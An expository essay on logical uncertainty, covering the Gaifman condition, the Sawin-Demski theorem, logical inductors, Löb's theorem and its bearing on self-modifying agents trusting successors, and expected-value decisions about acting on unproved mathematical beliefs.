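*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) combines the Gaifman condition with Cournot's principle, that an event of probability zero does not happen. It follows from this principle that an agent should give some credence to anything that might be true. The strong form of the principle covers every sentence that is true in at least one structure, and it conflicts with the Gaifman condition. Some nonstandard structure satisfies the Peano axioms and contains a bad output of prg,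 so the strong principle requires a positive credence in the bad output, while the Gaifman condition requires a credence of 0. A logical inductor gives the bad output a positive credence, as the strong principle requires.

Hutter and colleagues choose a weaker form of the principle, which ignores structures where a generalisation fails but no counterexample has a name in the language. They construct credences that meet both this weaker principle and the Gaifman condition. An agent with these credences can become arbitrarily confident of any true generalisation about its observations by seeing enough instances. They also defend theorems about infinite limits against critics who consider them irrelevant because experience is always finite. They argue that it is usually easier to prove a result about the limit first and improve on it afterwards, and that the Gaifman condition helps in finding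 good starting credences for finite cases.

Gaifman and Snir prove a stronger result about learning. If an agent's observations eventually distinguish every possible world from every other, its credence in any hypothesis tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. Two agents that rule out the same hypotheses at the start will also come to agree. Both results hold with probability 1 according to the agent's own initial credences, so they can't justify those credences to somebody who doubts them. Gaifman and Snir also can't estimate how long agreement will take without further assumptions.

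### Why no program can follow it

Under the Gaifman condition, the agent cannot be uncertain about any sentence of pure arithmetic. For example, it has credence 1 in the conjunction of any finite number of instances of the generalisation about prg. Its credence in the generalisation must equal the limit of these credences as more instances are included, so it must be certain of the generalisation too.

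The twin prime conjecture is a more complicated case. It states that for every x there is a y greater than x such that y and y + 2 are both prime. This is a Π2 sentence, which has the form "for every x there is a y such that", followed by a condition that a calculation can check. If there is a twin prime pair above a given x, a calculation proves it, and the agent's credence that there is one is 1. If there is none, the agent can prove that each candidate fails, and the Gaifman condition makes it certain that they all do. The agent is therefore certain of the right answer for every x. Applying the condition again gives the whole conjecture credence 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The same argument works for any number of alternations between "for every" and "there is", so the agent's credence in each sentence of arithmetic equals its truth value.

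Gaifman and Snir describe agents that are certain of all true arithmetic and doubt only facts about the world, such as how a coin will land. But by Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an agent's credences, so no program can compute them, even as the limit of a series of approximations. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the credences of Hutter and colleagues have no computable approximation, and credit this result to Will Sawin and Abram Demski.

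It is also hard for an agent to be open-minded about the world. Gaifman and Snir prove that to give positive credence to wider classes of consistent hypotheses, an agent must have credences in simple statements about observations that are harder to define. A program can't avoid all dogmatism. Suppose a program computes the agent's credences about coin tosses. A second program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next outcome to which the agent gives credence at most 0.6, given the sequence so far. The agent's credence in the first n outcomes is at most 0.6^n, so by the Gaifman condition it gives credence 0 to the hypothesis that the tosses follow this sequence forever. Even if every toss agreed with the hypothesis, the agent would never come to believe it.

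### Sawin and Demski's theorem

A computable agent can easily achieve certainty about Π1 sentences, the generalisations whose instances a finite calculation can check, if that is its only aim. It can believe every Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample. A systematic search will eventually find one for any false sentence, and the agent will never reject a true sentence because it has no counterexamples.

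Sawin and Demski worked out the drawback at a research workshop in July 2013, and MIRI later released their report, *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences will disbelieve true Π2 sentences*. They consider a computable agent whose credence in every true Π1 sentence tends to 1. They prove that if the agent's credences also satisfy "some plausible coherence properties", which the abstract does not list, the agent must have arbitrarily low limiting credences in some short, true Π2 sentences.

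One version of the argument requires only that the agent's credence in each sentence approaches a limit, and that if two sentences contradict each other, their limiting credences add up to at most 1.

Suppose first that the twin prime conjecture is false. Then some number a has no twin primes above it. "There are no twin primes above a" is a true Π1 sentence, so the agent's credence in it tends to 1. This sentence contradicts the conjecture, so the agent's credence in the conjecture tends to 0. The same reasoning applies to every false Π2 sentence, because some x has no suitable y, and the statement that it has none is Π1.

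Suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a limiting credence of at least 0.1. A program could then track the agent's credence in any Π2 sentence and guess "true" on days when it was above 0.05 and "false" on other days. The guess might change many times, but it would eventually settle on the right answer.

No program can eventually settle on the correct truth value of every Π2 sentence. We can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence S equivalent to "for every day, there is a later day on which the program guesses that S is false". S is a Π2 sentence, because we can check the program's guess on any day by running it. If S is true, the program guesses "false" infinitely often, so it never settles on "true". If S is false, the program guesses "false" only finitely often, so it wrongly settles on "true". Some true Π2 sentence must therefore have a limiting credence below 0.1, and the same argument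 works for any smaller positive number.

S is an example. If it were false, the agent's credence in it would stay above 0.05 from some day on. That can't happen, because the agent's credence in a false Π2 sentence tends to 0. So S is true, and its limiting credence is at most 0.05. S is also short, since it only has to describe the agent's program and mention the number 0.05, so the agent can't avoid the problem by being accurate about short sentences.

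The agent that believes every Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample shows how this happens. Suppose the largest twin primes it has found are 107 and 109. It has no counterexample to "there are no twin primes above 109", so it believes that sentence and must doubt the twin prime conjecture. When it finds 137 and 139, it gives up that belief and believes instead that there are none above 139. If the conjecture is true, each of these beliefs is eventually refuted, but the agent always replaces it with another.

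The theorem guarantees only that the agent has low credence in some true Π2 sentences, which needn't include any that mathematicians care about. S itself is artificial. If the agent also becomes certain of everything it proves, the only Π2 truths at risk are those its axioms can't prove. Such an agent would come to believe the twin prime conjecture, for example, if it found a proof.

### Can a coherent agent meet the theorem's premise?

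The rule about contradictory sentences is much weaker than full coherence, which requires the limiting credences to obey all the laws of probability and to be 1 for every theorem of Peano arithmetic. If an agent's credences are computable and approach fully coherent limits, the agent can't become certain of every true Π1 sentence.

Suppose that some agent did become certain of every true generalisation. Let R be a sentence equivalent to the claim that the agent's credence in R starts to stay below 0.6 no later than it starts to stay above 0.4. The credence "starts to stay" below 0.6 on the first day from which it is below 0.6 forever, and similarly for staying above 0.4. Because the credence approaches a limit, it must eventually stay below 0.6, above 0.4, or both.

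Suppose R is true, and the credence starts to stay below 0.6 on day 30. Then "The credence is below 0.6 on every day from day 30 on" is a true Π1 sentence, so the agent becomes certain of it. The agent can also prove that the credence did not start to stay above 0.4 before day 30, by calculating the credence for one later day on which it was 0.4 or less. Together these facts imply R, so full coherence gives R a limiting credence of 1, which contradicts its credence staying below 0.6.

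If R is false, the credence starts to stay above 0.4 on some day, say day 20, and has not yet started to stay below 0.6. The agent becomes certain that the credence is above 0.4 from day 20 on, and can prove that it was at least 0.6 on day 20 or some later day. Together these imply that R is false, so the limiting credence in R must be 0. But the credence stays above 0.4, which is again a contradiction.

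Sawin and Demski's premise can therefore hold only for an agent that breaks some of the laws of probability even in the limit. A logical inductor's limiting credences are fully coherent, so no choice of betting criterion could have made it certain of every true Π1 sentence. But the argument about R shows only that a coherent agent must doubt at least one of these sentences, whereas the criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues makes a logical inductor doubt every one that its axioms can't prove.

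### What an agent can give up

No agent can be computable, settle on a credence in every sentence, be fully coherent in the limit, and also become certain of every true Π1 sentence.

The credences of Hutter and colleagues are not computable. They are useful as a description of what a perfect reasoner would believe, but a bounded agent can't aim to approach them, because no program converges to them on every sentence.

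The agent that believes every Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample gives up coherence. It will eventually be right about each generalisation it can test, which may be enough if it only needs to predict programs like prg. But it doesn't distinguish well-supported conjectures from doubtful ones. In 1984 it would have been as sure of Mertens's conjecture as of Goldbach's, although there was already a heuristic argument against Mertens's. If it also draws conclusions about Π2 sentences, it will reject some true ones.

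An agent can avoid permanently rejecting true generalisations if its credence in them never settles. For example, it could raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture to 0.9 whenever it finds a larger pair of twin primes, and lower it gradually while it searches for the next one. If there are infinitely many pairs, its credence returns to 0.9 infinitely often. If there is a last pair, its credence falls to 0. The agent's credence behaves differently in the two cases, but at any particular moment nobody can tell from it whether the current decline will end. A logical inductor can't behave like this, because a trader could profit from the swings.

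A logical inductor gives up certainty instead. This is probably the smallest loss for an agent that mostly relies on instances, because its credences in the instances still tend to 1, and a limiting credence of 0.999 in the generalisation would serve almost as well as 1. But the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee 0.999. It only requires the limiting credence in an underivable generalisation to lie between a lower bound near 0 and an upper bound near 1, and the theorems about calibration don't cover such sentences.

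The agent can become certain of particular generalisations by adopting them as axioms, though doing so carries risks. Garrabrant and colleagues show that it can also condition on an infinite list of sentences if a program can generate the list quickly. But if every sentence on the list is true, Gödel's theorem applies to the enlarged axioms too, so the agent will still doubt some other true Π1 sentence.

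## Can an agent believe that its own reasoning is consistent?

The best-known true generalisation that an agent cannot derive is that its own axioms are consistent. For each number n, Peano arithmetic can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. But it cannot prove the general statement that this holds for every n, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that no consistent formal system containing Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

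An agent that reasons from the Peano axioms can prove that, for every n, the axioms prove the statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If the statement is true for a given n, checking every proof up to that length proves it. If it is false, the axioms are inconsistent and prove everything, including the statement. But the agent can't conclude from this that the statement is true for every n, which would mean that its axioms are consistent, because it has not ruled out that they are inconsistent.

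An agent's inability to prove its own axioms consistent is no reason to doubt them. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency, so a consistency proof from the axioms themselves would not reassure anyone who doubted them. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction over infinite ordinals that Peano arithmetic lacks. Mathematicians can also prove it in standard set theory. But an agent that adopts Gentzen's induction or set theory has a new system, whose consistency it again can't prove.

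### Löb's theorem

An agent that trusts its own proofs might want to assert that, for every statement P, if its axioms prove P, then P is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P" only when they already prove P. For example, Peano arithmetic can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable in Peano arithmetic, then it is true" only if it can also prove Goldbach's conjecture.

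The proof uses Gödel's method to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". It also relies on two facts that the agent can prove about proofs. The first is that joining a proof of A to a proof of "if A then B" gives a proof of B. The second is that whenever a statement is provable, its provability is provable too, because a machine can check the proof.

Suppose the agent has proved "if P is provable, then P". It can then reason that if L were provable, "if L is provable, then P" would be provable too, because it is equivalent to L. "L is provable" would also be provable, by checking the proof of L. Together these would give a proof of P, and by the starting assumption P would then be true. The agent has therefore proved "if L is provable, then P". This is equivalent to L, so the agent has proved L. Checking that proof establishes that L is provable, and P follows.

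Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is the consistency statement. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves 0 = 1.

The agent could add the principle as an axiom instead of deriving it, but the result depends on which axioms the principle covers. If it covers only the old axioms, and they are true, the agent gets a stronger system that proves the old one consistent but can't prove its own consistency. If the principle covers the enlarged system, including the principle itself, then by Löb's theorem that system proves every P and is inconsistent.

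A bounded agent can avoid the problem by trusting only short proofs, but only one case at a time. For any particular P and n, it can prove "if P has a proof of at most n symbols, then P" by checking every candidate proof. If one of them proves P, so can the agent, and if none does, the condition is false. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle again when the agent tries to cover all cases at once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. Roughly, it concerns a list of statements and a limit on proof length that grows fast enough along the list. If the axioms prove that, from some point on, every statement with a proof inside its limit is true, then they prove all the statements from some point on.

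Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both do. This conditional is provable from the axioms, so by Löb's theorem P is too, and the programs cooperate. Critch's version of the theorem extends such results to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

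### Approving a successor

An agent's inability to prove "whatever I prove is true" matters most when it must rely on proofs it has not yet seen. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that build other agents much like themselves or rewrite their own programs. They call such agents "tiling" because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor.

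Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, and is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can show that the successor will take an action b only if the successor's axioms prove "b is safe". To conclude that b is safe, the agent also needs to prove "if the successor's axioms prove that b is safe, then b is safe". If the successor has the same axioms as the agent, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe.

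The parent can derive what it needs if the successor's axioms are weaker. Suppose "b is safe" means that a certain program never reaches a forbidden state, which is a Π1 sentence. Consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic never prove a false Π1 sentence, so the parent only has to prove that the successor's axioms are consistent. An agent with all of Peano arithmetic can do this for IΣ_10, the fragment that allows induction only on formulas up to level Σ_10. An agent with IΣ_10 can do it for IΣ_9, and so on. Each generation loses a level of induction, and ten generations after IΣ_10 the descendant has only the weakest kind left. The descendants can prove less and less, so the design is useless for an agent that wants to improve itself.

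Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that a parent agent can't check a smarter successor's actions one by one, because a parent able to work out in advance what its successor would do in every situation would already be as capable as the successor. The parent has to reason about the successor abstractly instead. They call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict minds smarter than our own. The natural abstract argument is that the successor reasons as the parent does, and the parent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But an agent can't derive the premise that its own reasoning is sound.

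Practical agents would rarely prove that anything is safe. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, but think an agent might still want something close to formal proof before making a dangerous change to itself, just as engineers use formal methods for autopilot software. They list the problem, which they call the Löbian obstacle, as open.

Trusting the successor without a reason causes a different failure, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button on some day, but it doesn't matter which. Each morning it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure somebody presses the button, so it can safely wait. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. The agent's belief that someone will press the button is false, but it never runs into a contradiction, because on every day it remains possible that someone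 will press the button later.

### Credences about one's own credences

An agent that can't prove its reasoning is sound may still be able to assign sensible credences to statements about its own beliefs. Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this in 2013 and developed it at a MIRI workshop with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They added a symbol P to the agent's language so that the agent could state claims about its own credences and be uncertain about them.

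The agent can't know all its credences exactly. Let W be a sentence equivalent to "my credence in W is below 0.3", and suppose the agent knows its credence in W. If that credence is below 0.3, the agent is certain that W is true, so its credence is 1, which is a contradiction. If it is 0.3 or more, the agent is certain that W is false, so its credence is 0, which is also a contradiction.

Christiano and the others therefore asked for slightly less. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, they required that

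if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

P(φ) is the credence the agent actually has in φ, and P('φ') is the agent's own term for that credence. The principle makes the agent certain of every true statement that places its credence strictly between two rational numbers. If its credence is 0.7, the agent is certain that it is between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7.

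Under this principle the agent's credence in W must be exactly 0.3. If it were lower, say 0.2, the agent would be certain that its credence was between 0.1 and 0.3, and therefore certain of W. If it were higher, the agent would be certain that W was false. At 0.3, the agent is certain that its credence lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but uncertain whether it is below 0.3. It gives credence 0.3 to the possibility that its credence is a tiny amount below 0.3, and 0.7 to the possibility that it is 0.3 or a tiny amount above.

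Christiano and the others used a theorem related to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that fully coherent credences with this property exist for any consistent theory. By contrast, Tarski had shown that no consistent system can have an equally accurate term for truth. The imprecision in the credences seems minor, since an agent rarely needs to know a credence to infinitely many decimal places.

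The larger drawback for a bounded agent is that no program can compute these credences, because they are fully coherent. The fixed-point theorem shows only that they exist. The principle also gives no guarantee about what the agent should expect if it took an action it is certain it won't take, because conditional credences are undefined when the condition has credence 0. This is awkward for an agent comparing possible successors, since it will build at most one of them.

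More importantly, an agent can know its credences without having reason to think them accurate. To approve a successor, it needs something like "if the successor is 99% sure that b is safe, then b probably is safe", which the principle doesn't supply. Christiano's group said that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone developed a computable version of the principle and showed how a self-modifying agent could use it. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of Gödel's obstacles carry over to these early probabilistic logics.

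### What a logical inductor comes to trust

The logical inductor built by Garrabrant and colleagues is computable, and it learns from experience to trust its axioms. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, if the axioms are consistent, the inductor's credence on day n in "no proof of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" approaches 1 as n grows. This follows from provability induction, since each of these statements is a theorem that the agent can write down quickly by naming f(n) instead of writing out its digits. For example, if f(n) is a tower of n 2s, the agent becomes confident that even proofs too long to fit in the universe don't end in a contradiction.

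A logical inductor can also come to trust stronger axioms than its own. If standard set theory is consistent, an inductor whose deductive process lists only the theorems of Peano arithmetic will learn, in the same sense, that set theory has no contradiction within f(n) symbols. Each instance is a statement about finitely many strings of symbols, so Peano arithmetic can verify it. An agent that reasons this way can become confident in a successor with stronger axioms, while an agent that demands proof could approve only a weaker one.

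That confidence is useful for the Π1 claims in the safety example. Suppose the successor proves from the axioms of set theory, in a million symbols, that a program never reaches a forbidden state. If the program did reach one after t steps, the record of the run would be a proof that it does, and the two proofs together would form a contradiction whose length we can estimate from t. An agent that is nearly sure there is no contradiction of that length should be nearly as sure that the program will stay safe for t steps. This confidence helps less with a proof that a program will eventually do something, such as press a button, because consistent axioms can still prove false claims of that kind.

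Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these two results are unimpressive on their own. An agent could get them by assuming that every set of axioms is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction. But that agent would also trust inconsistent axioms until the contradiction turned up, which might take longer than the age of the universe. A third theorem shows that logical inductors avoid this problem when a program can quickly list sets of axioms that are all inconsistent. The inductor's credence on day n that the nth set is inconsistent then approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. This guarantee does not extend to a single inconsistent set among many consistent ones, unless some quick method can pick it out.

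These results don't make the agent certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length. The axioms don't prove the full consistency statement, so by the non-dogmatism theorem the agent's limiting credence in it stays below 1, and the criterion doesn't require that credence to be high. The agent can therefore be nearly sure that any search it can describe will fail to find a contradiction within any computable time limit, and still have real doubts about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

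### Trusting its later beliefs

An agent needs to trust more than its own consistency, because it also plans around beliefs it will form later, after more thought. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a logical inductor's current credence is close to the credence it expects to have on a given later day. For example, if a list of statements can be generated quickly, the inductor can't keep assigning them 0.4 indefinitely while expecting to assign them 0.9 a week later.

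They also prove a self-trust theorem. In rough form, for statements from a quick list and any threshold p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

If the agent supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ, its credence in φ on that supposition is at least about 0.95, even if it currently thinks φ unlikely. This is the closest the agent comes to believing that whatever it proves is true, except that it trusts its later confidence rather than its proofs.

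The exact statement has to allow for sentences about the agent itself. Let φ be equivalent to "my credence in φ next week will be below 0.5". If the agent supposes that this credence will be 0.5 or more, φ is false on that supposition, so the agent's credence in φ should be close to 0, not 0.5. The theorem avoids this problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later credence passes 0.5. If the agent supposes only that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, it can't tell which side of 0.5 that credence will fall on, and its credence in φ is about 0.5.

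The same uncertainty lets the agent handle a series of such sentences. If the nth sentence is equivalent to "my credence in this on day n is below 0.8", the agent's credence in it on day n approaches 0.8 as n grows. No efficient trader can predict whether that credence will be slightly above or below 0.8. Christiano's principle gives the corresponding answer for W, but a program can compute the logical inductor's credences.

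This self-trust does not solve the problem of building successors, because it covers only the later beliefs of the same logical inductor. A redesigned successor would have to earn trust through its record, as Ramanujan did with Hardy. Like provability induction, the theorem also gives no bound on when its guarantee takes hold, and an agent may have only one chance to decide whether to rewrite itself, early on and before then.

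### Trust without a proof of soundness

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. This is compatible with Soares and Fallenstein's warning, because an agent can escape Löb's theorem and still face other problems of self-reference. Armstrong had not shown that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch some results of that kind.

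Trust can be defined by what an agent prefers. One agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the chance. The other agent can be its own later self, so an agent trusts itself over time if it never prefers to rewrite its future decisions. It can meet this condition without proving that those decisions will be good.

The simplest result concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance, meaning an action for every observation it might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are). The result assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that utility depends only on how the agent behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. The two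 policies have the same expected utility because the world is fair, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already fixed all its future actions isn't trusting anyone. This approach also violates the requirement that a parent should not have to predict everything its successor will do. They therefore consider an agent that chooses one action at a time while still uncertain about its other choices.

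Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If each time it is confident that it will press red the other time, it does better to press red, so it ends up with $5. It would get $10 if it rewrote itself to press green both times. To rule out such cases, the second result assumes that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good to the agent when considered separately. Together with fairness, this implies that the agent won't strictly prefer to rewrite itself.

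But the results depend almost entirely on the added assumption. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their agent trusts itself because they assumed, without justification, that it thinks its own decisions are good. They present the theorems as sketches. The results show that Löb's theorem need not stop an agent that weighs expected utilities from trusting itself, but not what would justify its trust in a smarter successor.

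### Does accepting the axioms already commit an agent to their consistency?

Some philosophers think that an agent which accepts the Peano axioms needs no further evidence for their consistency. Solomon Feferman, who studied the question from the 1960s on, held that anyone who accepts a set of axioms should also accept statements expressing that the axioms are sound, even though they can't derive those statements from the axioms. It would be odd to accept every axiom and rule of inference but doubt whether the results are true. Walter Dean calls the general view the implicit commitment thesis.

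If accepting axioms commits an agent to their consistency, the agent can add a statement that they are consistent, then a statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939. He continued them past all the finite stages, using programs to represent infinite ordinals, and proved that every true Π1 sentence becomes a theorem soon after the first infinite stage. But the program in his proof depends on the sentence, and to know that this program represents an ordinal, the agent would already have to know that the sentence is true. Repeatedly trusting its axioms therefore doesn't give the agent a mechanical way to establish every true generalisation, and the restricted omega-rule fails for the same reason.

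Dean argues against the thesis itself. Some philosophers have reasons for accepting exactly one system and nothing beyond it. William Tait, for example, identifies finitist mathematics, which avoids completed infinities, with a system called primitive recursive arithmetic. A finitist can accept each theorem of that system as it is proved, but to accept that the whole system is consistent, she would need a principle that finitist reasoning doesn't supply. If the thesis were right, her position would be incoherent, because accepting the system would commit her to something beyond it. Dean thinks her position is coherent and concludes that the commitment can't come from accepting the axioms alone.

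False axioms also cause trouble for a strong version of the thesis. Adding the axiom "some proof in Peano arithmetic ends in a contradiction" to Peano arithmetic gives a system that is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But the new system proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and therefore that the new system is too. An agent that accepted these axioms and then added their consistency statement could derive a contradiction. A defender of the thesis could reply that this is the right result, because it shows that something is wrong with the axioms. Even so, adding the consistency statement is not always a harmless way to spell out what an agent already believes.

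Cezary Cieśliński offers a more moderate account, in which the commitment concerns what the agent has reason to believe. Under his rule, if it is believable that every instance of a generalisation is believable, then the generalisation is believable, unless the agent has a reason against it. The agent can prove that its axioms prove every instance of their own consistency statement. If it regards whatever its axioms prove as believable, the rule gives it a reason to believe the consistency statement. The exception blocks this conclusion for the system with the false axiom, because there the agent has a proof that its axioms are inconsistent.

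This argument accurately describes how someone who trusts the axioms would reason, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts them. If the agent's axioms were inconsistent, they would prove everything, including that every instance is provable. So the argument depends on its first step, where the agent treats whatever it proves as believable.

Much seems to depend on why the agent accepts the axioms. If it is only exploring what follows from them, it isn't committed to their consistency. If it accepts them because it thinks they are true of the numbers, their consistency follows, because true statements cannot imply a contradiction. Logicians can formalize this argument by adding a word for "true" to Peano arithmetic, with the usual rules for "and", "not", "every" and so on. The agent can then prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent if it may also use that word in its induction axioms, but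 otherwise it gains no new theorems about numbers. So believing that the axioms are true yields their consistency only with a further assumption about how the agent may reason with truth, and a finitist in Tait's sense can decline both the belief and the assumption.

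## When should an agent act on a belief it cannot prove?

Some programs cooperate only after proving that their partner will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that such a program either finds a proof within its budget or does not. It therefore treats an unproved statement that is almost certainly true like one that is almost certainly false. An agent with credences can instead compare what it stands to gain and lose.

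Suppose an agent that acts on a statement gains 10 if the statement is true and loses 90 if it is false. Doing nothing has a value of 0. The agent can also give up 3 to run a calculation that settles the question, and then act only if the statement is true. If its credence in the statement is p, acting at once has an expected value of 10p − 90(1 − p), or 100p − 90, and checking first has an expected value of 10p − 3.

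| Credence | Act at once | Check first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −70 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −40 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 6.9 | 0 |

Acting at once is at least as good as checking when 100p − 90 ≥ 10p − 3, or when p is at least 29/30 (about 0.967). Between 0.3 and 29/30, the agent should check. Below 0.3, it should do nothing, because checking has a negative expected payoff.

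The gain of 10 doesn't affect the choice between acting and checking, since the agent gets it either way if the statement is true. Checking subtracts 3 for certain and avoids a loss of 90 with probability 1 − p, so the agent should skip the check when its doubt, 1 − p, is less than 3/90. A larger possible loss raises the credence the agent needs to skip the check, and a larger deduction for checking lowers it. If checking subtracts 9 or more, it is never worth doing, and the agent should act whenever its credence is above 0.9. This is often the case when the only proof is very long.

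### Relying on a generalisation a thousand times

Suppose the agent relies on a thousand instances of a generalisation, such as that prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, with the same stakes each time. If its credence in each instance is 0.99, acting on all of them without checking has an expected value of 9,000.

If the exceptions are independent, the agent should expect about ten of them, and its total will almost certainly be between 8,000 and 10,000. But one mistaken belief about how prg works could make all thousand instances fail together. The agent then has a 99% chance of gaining 10,000 and a 1% chance of losing 90,000. Its expected total is still 9,000, but an agent that couldn't survive losing 90,000 should not treat the two cases alike.

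Checking is also more worthwhile when errors are linked. If all the instances are true or false together, one check costing 3 protects the agent from a loss of 90,000, so the agent should check unless its credence is at least 29,999/30,000. If the instances are independent, each check covers only one, and the threshold stays at 29/30.

The agent may not need a separate check if it can see each result before acting again. When the errors are linked, it can stop after the first loss, so the expected value of acting is 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 90, or about 9,899, which is slightly better than running a check first. Linked errors are most dangerous when the losses stay hidden. For example, a faulty primality test might lead to thousands of weak encryption keys before anyone broke one.

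In all these cases, only the instances the agent will use matter. Mertens's conjecture is false, but an agent that relied on it for every x from 2 to 10^16 would have lost nothing.

### When no check can settle the statement

If the axioms can neither prove nor disprove a statement, the agent can't pay 3 to settle it, so it should act if its credence is above 0.9 and otherwise do nothing. Evidence that falls short of proof can still be worth paying for. Suppose the agent has credence 0.88 in a generalisation and 0.95 that a batch of its instances contains no exception. Without more evidence, it would do nothing. If the batch passes, its credence rises to 0.88/0.95, or about 0.926, and acting is worth about 2.6. The batch passes with probability 0.95, so the agent should pay up to 2.5 to check it.

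It is harder to see how an action's payoff could depend on a statement that nobody can settle. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that earlier examples of decisions under logical uncertainty involve only questions that a fixed calculation answers, because the game has to pay out at some point. The same is true of most practical uses of a generalisation. The agent loses 90 when it meets an exception, so exceptions it never meets do not affect its payoff.

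An agent can bet on a generalisation if the payment can be reversed. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe an asset that pays a dollar immediately, which the holder must return if a counterexample turns up. This works for a Π1 sentence but not for a Π2 sentence such as the twin prime conjecture, because no calculation could confirm a counterexample to the conjecture.

The bettors also cannot settle the statement by testing it on larger and larger finite ranges. For instance, "some number is at least as large as every number" is true on every range from 0 to t but false for the numbers as a whole. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable method can assign every sentence an asset whose value approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

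They propose a game between a verifier and a falsifier instead. For the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, the falsifier picks a finite set of numbers, and the verifier has to name a pair of twin primes above each of them. A calculation then settles who won, and the winner gets a dollar. The conjecture's price is what traders will pay to play as the verifier, which need not equal anyone's credence in it. A trader who was sure the conjecture is true might still pay little, because the falsifier could choose a number so large that the trader couldn't find a pair above it.

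### Holding a generalisation as a credence or as an axiom

An agent that adopts a generalisation as an axiom treats it as certain, so it has no reason to check it, even though checking was worth 1.5 more than acting at once at a credence of 0.95. The axiom makes the agent's proofs much shorter, but if the generalisation is false, they can lead to false or even contradictory conclusions.

A middle course is for the agent to reason under the assumption that a generalisation φ is true, while recording how probable it thinks φ is. Suppose it derives ψ from its axioms and φ. It records "if φ, then ψ", which it can prove from its axioms alone in about the same number of steps. If its credence in φ is 0.95, its credence in ψ should be at least 0.95, and may be higher because ψ could be true even if φ is false. For example, a number that passes Miller's test for every required base would very probably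 be prime even if the generalised Riemann hypothesis were false.

Doubts add up when a proof uses several assumptions. If the agent has credence 0.99 in each of three assumptions, its credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.97, whether or not the assumptions are independent. That is high enough to act on without checking in the example above. With ten such assumptions, this minimum falls to 0.90, and the agent would need either a better argument or a check. An agent that had adopted all ten as axioms would act immediately. If one of them turned out false, it would also struggle to know what to withdraw, unless it had kept track of which conclusions depended on that axiom.

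The record of assumptions covers only what the agent has derived. To anticipate consequences of φ that it hasn't derived, the agent can use conditional credences. Its credence in A given φ is its credence in "A and φ" divided by its credence in φ, capped at 1. The cap is needed because an agent that is still learning how "and" works may give "A and φ" credence 0.12 and φ only 0.01, which would make the ratio 12.

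A theorem called *closure under conditioning* shows that a logical inductor can rely on these credences in the long run. If a sequence of credences is a logical inductor for some axioms, then the same sequence conditioned on φ is a logical inductor for those axioms plus φ. The conditional credences therefore have all the properties of a logical inductor's ordinary credences. For instance, if a program can quickly write out a list of consequences of φ, the agent comes to believe them, conditional on φ, long before it can prove them.

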